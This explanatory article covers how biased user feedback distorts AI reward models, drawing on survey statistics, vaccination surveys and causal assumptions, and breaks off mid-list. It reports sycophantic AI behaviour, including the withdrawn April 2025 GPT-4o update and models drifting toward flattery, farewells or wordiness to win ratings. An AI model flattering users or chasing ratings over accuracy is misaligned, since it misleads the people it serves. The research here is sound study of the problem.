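# Skewed user feedback in AI training, and whether a wider pool of users corrects it

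## How user feedback becomes training data

Companies that run AI chatbots and recommendation systems record how people react to them and use those records to train later versions. The feedback can be explicit, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers, or implicit, such as a click or a user continuing a conversation. The people whose reactions a company records and uses are its feedback pool. The people whose preferences it wants the training data to represent are the target population. The two rarely match, because users decide for themselves whether to react and can react only to what the system showed them. Whether enlarging the pool corrects the mismatch depends on how it arose.

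Mistakes in using feedback as training data can reach the released product. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that was noticeably sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice). The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training, among other changes, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

### From a chat window to a new model

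A chatbot starts as a language model that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, and after that on feedback. This last stage is called reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, one or more reward signals rate them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). User feedback is one possible source of those ratings.

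*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how one kind of reaction, the heart that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer, becomes training data. A user adds one by holding a finger on the answer and picking the heart. The answer then goes into the training data with a label of 1, together with the prompt and up to ten turns of earlier conversation. An answer without a heart gets a 0, whether the user disliked it, liked it and moved on, or didn't know that hearts existed. Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which a tenth had hearts. They used this set to train a reward model, which predicts from past feedback what people will like and then scores another model's answers. Their reward model estimates the probability that an answer will get a heart.

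In the next stage, reinforcement learning, a larger chat model wrote four answers to each prompt, and the researchers used the best one to update it. A penalty kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The heart signal had a weight of 0.1 or 0.3 and was combined with two other reward models trained on expert annotators' comparisons, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (0.3). When Meta served the two resulting models to randomly assigned users, they drew 9.7% and 28% more hearts than a version trained without the heart signal. Those new hearts could then be used to train the next model.

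The cycle can run many times. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, eight of which followed the public launch. Before training, the team filters logged conversations for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates, limits any one character to 3% of the sample, and ensures that at least a tenth of the samples are opening exchanges. These choices also alter whose conversations count, and by how much. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, repeats the cycle much faster. It turns users' responses to the assistant's work into reward signals and can release a retrained model as often as every five hours, according to Jackson, Trapani and colleagues in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*.

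### From choices to numbers

Users can rate a single answer with a heart or a thumb. In the more common design, people compare answers, usually two to four, that models have written to the same prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such comparisons. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources, and the rater preferred that answer.

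To turn many such choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assigns each answer a reward, r, and assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answers A and B have equal rewards, the probability that a rater chooses A is one half. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is about 73%, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding five points to both rewards does not change the probability. Training sets the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. With just two answers, the best-fitting gap can be calculated directly from the share p of raters who chose A. It is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p).

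A hypothetical example shows how a skewed pool of users changes the reward gap between two answers. An assistant can answer a recipe request in a chatty style or a plain one. Frequent users make up 30% of the target population, and 80% of them prefer the chatty answer. Occasional users make up the other 70%, and 30% of them prefer it. Across the whole population, 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 45% prefer the chatty answer, so the reward gap should be about −0.20, slightly in favour of the plain one. But frequent users rate more often and supply 60% of the comparisons. The recorded share preferring the chatty answer is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%, and the fitted gap is +0.41. Reinforcement learning will push the assistant towards chattiness, although 55% of the population prefers the plain answer.

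Preference bias is the difference between the preferences in the feedback and those the target population would express about the same choices. Here it is 15 percentage points. The case also involves aggregation, the rule that turns many people's judgements into one training signal. The rule here fits one reward per answer to the pooled choices, and the reward doesn't show that two groups of users wanted different things. Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025), in *Position*, object to losing this information. They cite an analysis of two public preference datasets in which raters disagreed on more than 30% of examples and plain error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those disagreements.

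### Whose judgements

Hired annotators judge answers under written guidelines. Nie and colleagues had millions of real conversations to draw on but kept annotators as the main source of reward, because users' reactions stayed noisy after heavy filtering, while the team could control the quality and make-up of the annotators' data. Han and colleagues, by contrast, argue that annotators following a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the product's users. Outsiders can rarely check who the annotators are. Xu and colleagues, who compare building a preference dataset to running a survey, note that the makers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds and training after 2022.

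Survey recruiters try to find participants who together represent a population. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling firm YouGov recruit 15,000 people in five countries, representative of each country by age, gender, education and region. Each participant judged answers to 20 prompts, which were drawn at random from a list of 60 rather than chosen by the participant.

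Volunteers on comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena write their own prompts, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. Nobody recruits these volunteers, and they come because they are interested in comparing models.

Ordinary users come for things like a recipe or a bug fix, not to rate responses, though some leave ratings along the way. Their feedback is the closest to real use and the cheapest to collect in bulk, but the developer has the least control over who gives it and what it covers.

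### Five places where skew can enter

Skew can begin with who uses the system, and on what terms. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may train on conversations from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but does not train on those of business customers by default. So an accountant who drafts letters on her firm's business account normally contributes no training data, while her brother, who plans holidays on a personal account, may contribute a good deal. People who have never used a chatbot contribute none.

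Feedback also depends on which users choose to respond. A cook whose sauce split goes back to the chat and presses thumbs-down, while one whose sauce turned out well sits down to dinner without rating the answer. If someone who has opted out of training gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI's policy still allows the company to train on the entire conversation. Anthropic also stores the whole conversation when a user rates an answer.

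Both are forms of self-selection, in which people decide whether to use a system and whether to give feedback, for reasons linked to what they would say. That link skews the ratings. If cooks decided at random whether to press the buttons, there would be few ratings, but they would be unbiased.

When users rate answers to their own prompts, their background affects both the questions and the ratings. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who are more likely to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like the jargon. A reward model fitted to those ratings may give credit to the jargon itself, and a parent who asks about a child's fever would then get an answer written for a doctor.

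Raters can also choose only among the answers they are offered. Suppose a grieving user asks a chatbot for a reply that draws on their faith, but both candidate responses are secular. The user picks the kinder one, and the dataset records a preference between two secular answers. Zhang and colleagues compare this to offering an apple or a banana to someone who wants a mamey, a tropical fruit. Recommendation systems have the same problem, called algorithmic confounding: users' preferences mix with the effects of what the algorithm chose to show them, and the recorded data doesn't separate the two. A click on the film at the top of the page may reflect the user's taste or just the film's position. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) used simulations to study what happens when developers keep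 retraining on such data.

Finally, the same person may judge differently at different points in a conversation. For example, a traveller asks about trains, and the assistant asks which day. The traveller answers without rating the question, then gives a thumbs-up to the timetable that follows. Nie and colleagues found this pattern in their data, and found that it led the reward model to favour wordy answers over clarifying questions. They also found that users tend to press thumbs-up as a conversation ends, when pleasantries are common. In Han and colleagues' data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, and the model with the heaviest weight on hearts used the word in 2.8% of its responses, up from 0.72%. The hearts may well be sincere, but users attach them to the farewell, when the useful answer may have come earlier.

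### Three meanings of broader enrolment

Proposals to widen the feedback pool can mean recruiting more people of the same kind, recruiting kinds of people who were missing, or hearing from more of the existing users who had stayed silent. These have different effects, as the recipe case shows.

Collecting ten times as many ratings from the same mix of frequent and occasional users would again give 60% for the chatty answer, with less random error. If the developer persuaded the silent occasional users to respond as often as the frequent ones, the mix would return to 30:70 and the recorded share would fall to the correct 45%, provided the silent users judge answers as the other occasional users do. The existing ratings cannot confirm that assumption. If the target population includes people who do not use the assistant, like the accountant's mother, the developer has to recruit them outside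 the app.

Adding users to the pool does not by itself change the replies they choose between. A religious user who joins and is shown two secular replies to a message about a bereavement still cannot record a preference for a religious one.

### When the feedback is accurate and the result is still bad

Preference bias is a measurement error in which the feedback doesn't match what the target population prefers. Feedback can also be accurate when the preference itself doesn't serve the people who hold it. Suppose that 70% of the whole population, shown two reviews of their own business plan, would choose the flattering one, and that exactly 70% of the choices in the feedback pool are for the flattering review. The preference bias is zero, but a model trained on that feedback will still flatter people about plans that are going to lose them money.

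Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, offer some evidence that this happens. They studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that a chat could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. In one pattern, users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word. Some sent the messages and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline rate.

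The thumbs-up rates are weaker evidence than they look because they come from people who chose to rate, and Sharma and colleagues caution that rated conversations differ from general traffic. Other users might have disliked the same answers, and if so, part of the problem is ordinary preference bias. Users' regret is more direct evidence because it comes from the people who asked for the messages and used them. But such cases were very rare, and the researchers could see regret only when a user voiced it in the same conversation.

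A perfectly representative pool of users would correct only the measurement error, and the flattering review would be as popular as before. To find out whether users benefit from what they prefer, a developer needs other data, such as a second rating from the same users after they have acted on the advice.

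## Statistical theory on larger and wider pools of respondents

In the recipe example, collecting more ratings from the same mix of users did not bring the recorded share any closer to the true one. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng derived a formula that covers all such cases after an agency asked him whether to trust a survey of 5% of a population or administrative records covering 80% of it. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, Meng (2018) splits the error of a sample average into three factors: data quality, data quantity, and the difficulty of the problem.

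### Three factors in the error of an average

Suppose the target population has N people and n of them respond. Write each person's opinion as a number, for example 1 if they prefer answer A and 0 if they prefer answer B. The average over everyone is then the share of the population that prefers A, and the average over the respondents is the recorded share. Meng's identity gives the gap between the two, which in this case is the preference bias:

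respondents' average − population average = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

The first factor, ρ, is the correlation across the whole population between a person's opinion and whether they responded (1 for yes, 0 for no). It is positive if people who prefer A respond more often than people who prefer B, and zero if responding is unrelated to opinion.

The second factor depends on the number of nonrespondents per respondent. It is zero when everyone responds and grows as the pool becomes a smaller fraction of the population.

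The third factor, σ, is the standard deviation of opinion, a measure of how much people differ. For a choice between two answers, σ is largest, at 0.5, when the population splits evenly. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single respondent would be enough.

The identity is pure algebra, so it holds however people came to respond, provided the recorded answers are their real opinions. But nobody can calculate ρ from the feedback alone, because it contains no data on people who didn't respond. Meng could estimate ρ for election surveys only because the election later showed how everyone had voted.

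Random sampling keeps ρ very small, typically about 0.0001 in a population of 100 million. When people select themselves, ρ can be much larger.

### The worth of 100,000 ratings

Suppose an assistant has 100 million users who split evenly between two answers, so σ is 0.5. Of these users, 100,000 compare the answers, and the correlation between responding and preferring A is 0.005. There are 999 silent users for each respondent, and the square root of 999 is about 31.6. The error is 0.005 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.079, or about 8 percentage points. About 58% of respondents therefore prefer A, and a Bradley–Terry fit gives A a reward advantage of 0.32 over an answer that is equally popular among all users.

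Meng expresses such a loss as an effective sample size, the size of a simple random sample whose average would typically be just as far off. A random sample of 40 people has a standard error of 0.5/√40, which is also 7.9 points, so the 100,000 ratings are about as accurate as 40 random ones. The usual formula for a margin of error assumes random sampling. For 100,000 ratings it gives about 0.3 points either way, and a developer relying on it would be confident that A was the more popular answer. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

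With so few people responding, even a correlation of 0.005 reflects a considerable difference in behaviour. It arises here if 116 of every 100,000 users who prefer A respond, against 84 of every 100,000 who prefer B. The value is realistic, at least for elections. Meng compared a large online survey from 2016, the Cooperative Congressional Election Study, with the actual vote and estimated a correlation of about −0.005 for Trump voters, who were slightly less likely to report their preference. At that level, answers from 2.3 million people (1% of eligible voters) would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400.

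Whether a larger pool reduces the error depends on what happens to ρ as the pool grows. If ρ stayed at 0.005 while the number of respondents rose to a million, the error would fall from 8 points to 2.5. But suppose the developer makes the rating button more prominent and everyone becomes ten times as likely to respond. Then 1,158 out of every 100,000 users who prefer A respond, against 842 of those who prefer B. The recorded share is still 58%, and ρ has risen to 0.016. Another of Meng's formulas, for choices between two options, makes it easier to see why:

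effective sample size ≈ (f/Δ)² / (p(1 − p))

Here f is the fraction of the population that responds, p is the share that prefers A, and Δ is the difference between the response rates of people who prefer A and people who prefer B. Multiplying all response rates by ten multiplies both f and Δ by ten, so the effective sample size stays the same. If the population splits evenly and people who prefer A are 10% more likely to respond, the ratings are about as informative as 440 from a random sample, whether the developer has collected a hundred thousand or ten million. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), which studies data that online systems collect passively, also concludes that collecting more data is a very inefficient way to fix sampling problems.

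Under what Meng calls the Law of Large Populations, if ρ is the same in two populations, the error, measured in standard errors of a random sample, grows with the square root of N. A correlation of 0.005 puts the average 5 standard errors off in a population of one million and 50 off in a population of 100 million. The 2016 survey fitted this pattern, since on average, the more voters a state had, the further its actual result lay outside the survey's margin of error. But the law assumes that ρ does not change with N, which may well not hold for a feedback button.

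Size does help when the pool includes nearly everyone. *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), a blog discussion of this work, notes that a sample of 99% of the population has almost no error even if the sampling was somewhat biased. Meng compared records that cover 80% of a population with a 1% random survey to which 60% of people respond. The records are more accurate unless their ρ is more than about 26 times the survey's. That threshold falls to about 13 if the records cover only half the population, and chatbot feedback covers far less than half of all users.

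### Enrolling a second region

So far the extra respondents have come from the same population. In the next example, a company adds a group that was missing. It wants to measure user satisfaction in two regions, each with a million users. In region 1, 80% are satisfied. A feedback button is clicked by 0.1% of satisfied users and 0.3% of dissatisfied users, who have more reason to click. The company receives 800 clicks from satisfied users and 600 from dissatisfied ones, so recorded satisfaction is 57%. Doubling both click rates doubles both counts, so recorded satisfaction stays at 57%.

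The company then adds the button in region 2, where 60% of users are satisfied and the click rates are the same as in region 1. True satisfaction across the two regions is 70%.

| Feedback pool | Satisfied clicks | Dissatisfied clicks | Recorded satisfaction | Error against 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region 1 | 800 | 600 | 57% | −13 points |
| Region 1, click rates doubled | 1,600 | 1,200 | 57% | −13 points |
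| Regions 1 and 2 | 1,400 | 1,800 | 44% | −26 points |

Enrolling the missing half of the population doubled the error. With region 1 alone, two errors partly offset each other. Its users were more satisfied than the population as a whole, which raised the figure by 10 points, but dissatisfied users were more likely to click, which lowered it by 23. Adding region 2 removed the first error, so it no longer offset the second. In Meng's identity, the square-root factor fell by a third, as expected with more data, but the correlation tripled, from −0.007 to −0.023. The 1,400 clicks from region 1 were about as accurate as 13 random responses, and the 3,200 clicks from both regions were only as accurate as 3. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (2024) uses the same identity to explain how more data can worsen a machine-learning project's results.

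With different click rates, enrolling region 2 would have helped. If satisfied and dissatisfied users clicked equally often, recorded satisfaction would fall from 80% to the true figure of 70%. If satisfied users clicked three times as often as dissatisfied ones, it would fall from 92% to 87.5%, reducing the error from 22 points to 17.5. In that second case, leaving out region 2 and the unequal click rates would both push the figure up, so correcting either one would bring it closer to the truth.

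The company cannot tell from the clicks alone which of these situations it is in. It sees that 57% of clicks are positive in region 1 but only 33% in region 2, and may conclude that most people in region 2 are unhappy with the product, even though 60% of them are satisfied. To find out, it would have to ask some of the people who never click.

A lack of feedback from a whole group is just as hard to interpret. *Missing data as data* (Basiri and Brunsdon, 2022) gives the example of burglary counts taken from insurance claims. A neighbourhood with no claims may have had no burglaries, or its residents may have been too poor to buy insurance. Similarly, a language community that never presses thumbs-down may be content with a chatbot's answers, or it may have tried the chatbot once and left.

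### A test on vaccination surveys

Researchers can measure these errors only when they know the true figure for the whole population. They could do this for COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, because several surveys asked people whether they had received a dose while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's figures for January to May 2021.

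The largest survey, by the Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. Facebook invited a random sample of its users each day, but those invited chose whether to answer. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey had about 75,000 responses per wave. The third, a poll by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos, had about 1,000 per wave, from a panel that Ipsos had recruited through a random sample of home addresses.

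By May, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of vaccinated adults by 17 percentage points and the Household Pulse by 14. The Axios–Ipsos poll was never off by more than 4.2 points. At its worst, the Facebook survey had an effective sample size below 10. Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands*, repeated the calculation for February to May and found a median effective sample size of 15 for the Facebook survey and 859 for Axios–Ipsos, so the small poll kept most of the value of its 1,000 responses.

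Bradley and colleagues also found that enrolling a small number of people from a missing group, those who were otherwise offline, reduced the poll's error.

Yang and colleagues then ran the comparison in India, where Facebook's survey had about 25,000 responses a week. Official records showed that on average 35% of adults had received a first dose during the study period, while the survey's average was 71%. The survey's median effective sample size was 2. Even after weighting by age and gender, 74% of its respondents had a college education, compared with 13% of Indian adults.

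A telephone survey by the Indian polling organisation CVoter, with about 2,700 responses a week, was off by an average of 14 points, far better than 37, but its effective sample size was still only 9. After weighting, its respondents matched the census almost exactly on gender, age, education and urban-rural split. But people who answered the phone were evidently more likely to be vaccinated than people of the same age and education who did not. A developer who recruits raters to match a census could have the same problem.

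The comparison also shows that ρ alone can be misleading. The Indian Facebook survey had about half the ρ of the American one (0.0040 against 0.0079) but about three times the error. It reached a much smaller fraction of the population, so the identity multiplied its ρ by a much larger number.

Both comparisons rely on official counts, which contain errors, and on respondents answering honestly. Some of the gap may come from unvaccinated people who said they had received a dose. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, and the Facebook survey's operators raised it among their objections to the American study.

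### The dispute over a single measure of quality

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), who helped run the survey at Carnegie Mellon, replied to an early version of the American study in *Big data, big problems*. They agreed that their survey overestimated vaccination and that size does not guarantee accuracy, but they objected to judging the survey by its error on a national average. They had designed it to detect sudden rises in symptoms in particular counties, and a bias does little harm to that purpose if it changes slowly. They needed the large sample so that they could track many places separately.

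Reinhart and Tibshirani first tested how well the survey ranked the states by vaccination rate, a ranking a government might use to decide where to send help. The early version of the study had estimated that the survey was worth 20 random respondents, too few to include even one person from each state. Reinhart and Tibshirani simulated random samples of various sizes and checked how well each ranked the states. Matching the Facebook survey on 27 March 2021, close to its worst date, took nearly 4,000 random respondents. By summer it took 15,000 to 20,000, still well short of the survey's 250,000, so the bias did remove most of the survey's information.

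They also showed that ρ can rise while people's willingness to respond stays the same. In their model, half the population is keen on vaccination, and the other half is half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. Early in the campaign, when 20% of the keen half are vaccinated, the true rate is 15% and the survey's estimate is 18%. Later, when 80% of the keen half are vaccinated, the true rate is 60% and the estimate is 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12, and ρ rises too, even though each half is as likely to answer as before.

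Their last objection is that false answers can be mistaken for sampling bias. If an intimidating interviewer visits a perfectly random sample of people and all of them claim to be vaccinated when only half are, the error is 50 percentage points. A researcher who puts that error into Meng's identity will calculate a large ρ and wrongly blame the sampling instead of the interviewer. Meng had stated this limit himself. The correlations in the American and Indian studies may therefore reflect some misreporting as well as self-selection.

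Yang and colleagues' results support the operators on trends. For the week-to-week change in vaccination, the American survey had a median effective sample size of about 10,000, compared with 15 for the overall rate. In India the figures were about 1,900 and 2. For the gap between American women and men, the effective size was about 2,000. But the survey still exaggerated the increase in American vaccination by about 10 points, much as Reinhart and Tibshirani's own model predicts. Over the period Yang and colleagues studied, official uptake rose from 16% to 62%, while the survey's estimate rose from 21% to 77%.

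Trends in feedback are useful for comparing this month's model with last month's only while users' feedback habits hold steady, and a product update can easily change those habits. Suppose satisfaction in region 1 rises from 80% to 85% and click rates stay the same. Recorded satisfaction rises from 57% to 65%, which is the right direction but overstates the gain. Now suppose satisfaction stays at 80%, but the new version has a more inviting feedback button that raises the click rate of satisfied users from 0.1% to 0.15%. Recorded satisfaction then rises to 67%, so the developer sees a bigger improvement than in the first case although users are no happier.

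A reward model trained on comparisons learns from the level of support for each answer, so a steady bias does not cancel out. The bias does more damage when the choice is close. At the response rates from the earlier example, 116 against 84 per 100,000, the answer whose supporters respond more often wins the recorded vote if more than 42% of people prefer it. With 45% support, it gets a higher reward than its more popular rival, but with 20% it still loses.

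### Response rates and bias

The third kind of broader enrolment is hearing from existing users who have stayed silent, which in survey terms means raising the response rate. Groves and Peytcheva (2008), in *The impact of nonresponse rates on nonresponse bias*, collected 59 studies that had measured how far respondents differed from the full sample. Researchers can measure this if, for example, they have administrative records on everyone they invited. The studies' 959 estimates of bias had very little correlation with the surveys' response rates.

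Meng's identity helps to explain this result. A survey may have a single response rate, but ρ differs for each question. People who answer a long questionnaire about their town may own dogs as often as everyone else but vote much more often. Similarly, a feedback pool could accurately reflect how long users like their recipes but not how they want a chatbot to discuss religion, so developers have to check the pool separately for each topic.

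Brick and Tourangeau (2017) reanalysed the same data in *Responsive Survey Designs for Reducing Nonresponse Bias* and reached a conclusion more favourable to high response rates. They grouped the estimates by survey, 59 in all, and gave each survey a composite score for bias. They found that bias varied between surveys as well as between questions within a survey, and argued that a higher response rate can reduce it on average. *Response Rates and Responsive Design* (2017), a survey methodologist's commentary, notes that the results depended somewhat on how they built the composite score.

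The two analyses are compatible because the effect of a higher response rate depends on who the additional respondents are. In region 1, where 80% of users are satisfied, a campaign that made everyone ten times as likely to click would bring in 14,000 clicks, but recorded satisfaction would stay at 57%. Suppose the company instead showed a short question to randomly chosen users, which raised the response rate by one percentage point among both satisfied and dissatisfied users. It would receive fewer responses, 11,400, but recorded satisfaction would rise to 77%. This is closer to the true figure because the extra answers come from both groups at the same rate and far outnumber the original clicks, which overrepresent dissatisfied users. If dissatisfied users were more willing to answer the question, some of the bias would return.

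## Causal theory of users who judge answers to their own prompts

Meng's identity assumes that everyone faces the same choice between A and B and only some people report their opinion. But chatbot users also write their own prompts. Even if a cardiologist and a teenager rate every answer they receive, they rate answers to different prompts, so a developer could hear from every user and still not know what the teenager would think of the answers written for the cardiologist. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar analyse this problem with the methods statisticians use to study cause and effect in medical trials.

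### Prompts and answers as a treatment

Each patient in a drug trial has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, and researchers observe only one of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat a prompt x and its two candidate responses, y and y′, as the treatment, and the recorded choice as the outcome. The potential outcome L(x; y, y′) is 1 if a person who saw these texts would choose y, and 0 if they would choose y′. Everyone has a potential choice for every combination of texts, most of which they will never see.

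The developer wants to know E[L(x; y, y′)], the share of the target population that would choose y if everyone judged this pair. The log contains E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′], the share that chose y among the people who saw the pair. The difference between the two is the preference bias.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and stated assumptions together allow only one value for it. A larger sample cannot make a quantity identifiable. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer whose only measure of quality is an automated judge that favours long answers. The judge still favours long answers however many answers it scores.

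Kobalczyk and van der Schaar show that the recorded share equals the population share under three assumptions: consistency, no unobserved confounding, and overlap. The Bradley–Terry formula then converts that share into the correct reward gap.

### Where chat data break the assumptions

**Consistency** means that the recorded choice is the person's potential choice for the texts they saw: L = L(X; Y, Y′). Chat data may satisfy this roughly, but not always. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), people often have no real preference between two greetings or two routine facts, and rate them only because the task requires it. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that some voters may not read both answers carefully and that a slow response may put people off whatever it contains. The same person might then choose differently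 between the same texts on another day.

**No unobserved confounding** means that the texts people see are unrelated to what they would choose. In symbols, L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′), where ⊥ means "is independent of". Assigning prompts at random guarantees this. When users write their own prompts, a characteristic C, such as their profession or aim, can influence both what they ask and how they judge the answers, which makes C a confounder. If the developer records C, the assumption only has to hold among users with the same value of C: L(x; y, y′) ⊥ (X, Y, Y′) | C = c.

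Confounding is easier to avoid in recommendation systems than in chat. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that the operator of such a system knows everything that led to a recommendation, so in principle it can avoid unobserved confounding, although common engineering practices discard some of that information. In a chat, the user chooses the prompt, and the log rarely contains their reasons.

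**Overlap** means that every kind of user has some chance of judging every combination of prompt and answers: 0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′ | C = c) < 1. Ordinary chat data break this assumption whenever a group never asks a certain kind of question. Language makes the problem worse because so many texts are possible that almost none of them appear in the data.

Recording more about each user helps with confounding but makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) examines this tradeoff. Doctors as a group may ask about almost anything, but rural cardiologists over 60 who use a chatbot only at work probably ask about a narrower range of topics. A developer who compares users within such narrow groups will therefore find few prompts that several groups have judged.

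### The expert example in numbers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example of medical experts shows how large the bias can be. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, 100 of them experts. In one month the experts ask 810 niche medical questions and the other 900 users ask 90. Everyone votes on the answers they get, so experts cast 90% of the votes. 80% of experts and 30% of other users prefer a technical answer to a plain one.

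- Recorded share: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75%
- Population share: 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 35%

The fitted reward gap is +1.10 in favour of the technical answer, when it should be −0.62. Nobody withheld a vote, so a higher response rate could not have prevented the error.

Doubling both groups gives 1,620 expert votes and 180 non-expert votes, and the recorded share is still 75%. Doubling only the non-experts lowers it to 71%. To reach 35% this way, the company would need 81 times as many non-experts, or 72,900 people. Experts would then make up about 0.1% of the pool, which is far too few for everyday prompts, since both groups ask those at about the same rate. If the company instead showed the niche questions to 100 randomly chosen users, the result would usually fall within about 9 points of 35%.

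Weighting the votes by each group's share of the population would also give 35%, provided the company knows who is an expert and the 90 non-expert votes are typical of non-experts. Those votes may not be typical, because someone without medical training who asks a niche question may have lived with a rare disease for years and learned the vocabulary.

A developer might prefer 75% because experts ask most of these questions and the answers should suit the people who ask. That is reasonable if the reward model applies the preference only to niche questions and not to a worried parent's. Estimating each group separately, E[L | C = c], would avoid the dispute by giving 80% for experts and 30% for everyone else.

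Real data support parts of the example. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison site open only to clinicians, where 357 of them submitted 1,571 preferences on answers to their own questions. One clinician asked whether doctors routinely place stents inside the skull to treat strokes. Clinicians gave written reasons for 153 of their choices. About a third of those reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. But no lay people judged the same answers, so the data cannot show how far clinicians' tastes differ from other people's.

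Education seems to affect how patients judge medical answers. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, patients rated answers to questions about weight-loss surgery. For completeness, patients without formal qualifications gave physicians and a language model the same average score, 4.3, while university graduates gave the physicians 3.7 and the model 4.6.

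### Answer qualities that occur together

No dataset can cover every text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe texts by their features, such as the topic of the prompt or the length and truthfulness of the answer. If these features capture everything that affects people's choices, data covering every combination of features is enough for a reward model to predict choices about texts that nobody has judged.

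Some combinations are rare, however. Complete answers are seldom short, and questions about work tend to get formal replies. The mix also varies with the source of the prompts. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) found that structured formatting was relevant to 71% of comparisons from a general chatbot arena but only 20% in PRISM, probably because PRISM concentrates on questions about values. Training a reward model on PRISM alone would therefore provide much less evidence about whether people like bullet points.

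To measure the effect of rare combinations, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores answers from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They computed preferences from two of these qualities, weighting truthfulness at one quarter and instruction-following at three quarters. Each training set had 15,000 pairs of answers and a different correlation between the two qualities. They trained the reward model only on the texts and the resulting choices, then tested it on unseen pairs with the same correlation and on pairs in which the more truthful answer followed instructions less well.

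| Correlation in training data | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, shifted pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Accuracy on familiar data hardly changed, but accuracy on shifted pairs fell by almost 7 points. This is because a reward model can learn how people trade one quality against another only from pairs in which the two conflict. If the differences in scores follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(correlation)/π. The share is half at a correlation of 0 but only 14% at 0.9, or about 2,150 of 15,000 pairs. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the problem extends beyond artificial cases.

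More data of the same kind would help. With about 3.5 times as many pairs, the most correlated training set would contain as many conflicts as the uncorrelated one. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore call the loss of accuracy a statistical problem, not a failure of identifiability.

### When users' aims determine their prompts

Their other experiment included a confounder, the rater's aim in judging answers. It used HH-RLHF, a public dataset with two halves. In one, raters chose the more helpful answer, mostly to ordinary requests. In the other, they chose the less harmful answer, mostly to prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The dataset therefore doesn't show how the raters concerned with harm would judge answers to ordinary requests.

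Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, had filled this gap artificially. They had the language model GPT-3.5 judge answers by the opposite standard, for example choosing the less harmful answer to an ordinary request. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used these labels to control the link between aim and prompt type. Call this link a, the probability that the type of prompt matches the user's aim. At a = 0.5 the two are unrelated, and at a = 1 the aim fully determines the type. The researchers built six training sets of 30,000 comparisons with different values of a, and compared three designs of reward model, all of which received the user's aim as an input:

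- The Base model feeds the text and the aim into a single network, which produces the reward.
- The Multihead model first extracts features from the text without using the aim. It then passes them to one of two output networks, one for each aim.
- The Adversarial model adds a network that tries to guess the aim from the extracted features. Training penalises features that make guessing easy, which pushes the model to discard clues about the type of prompt.

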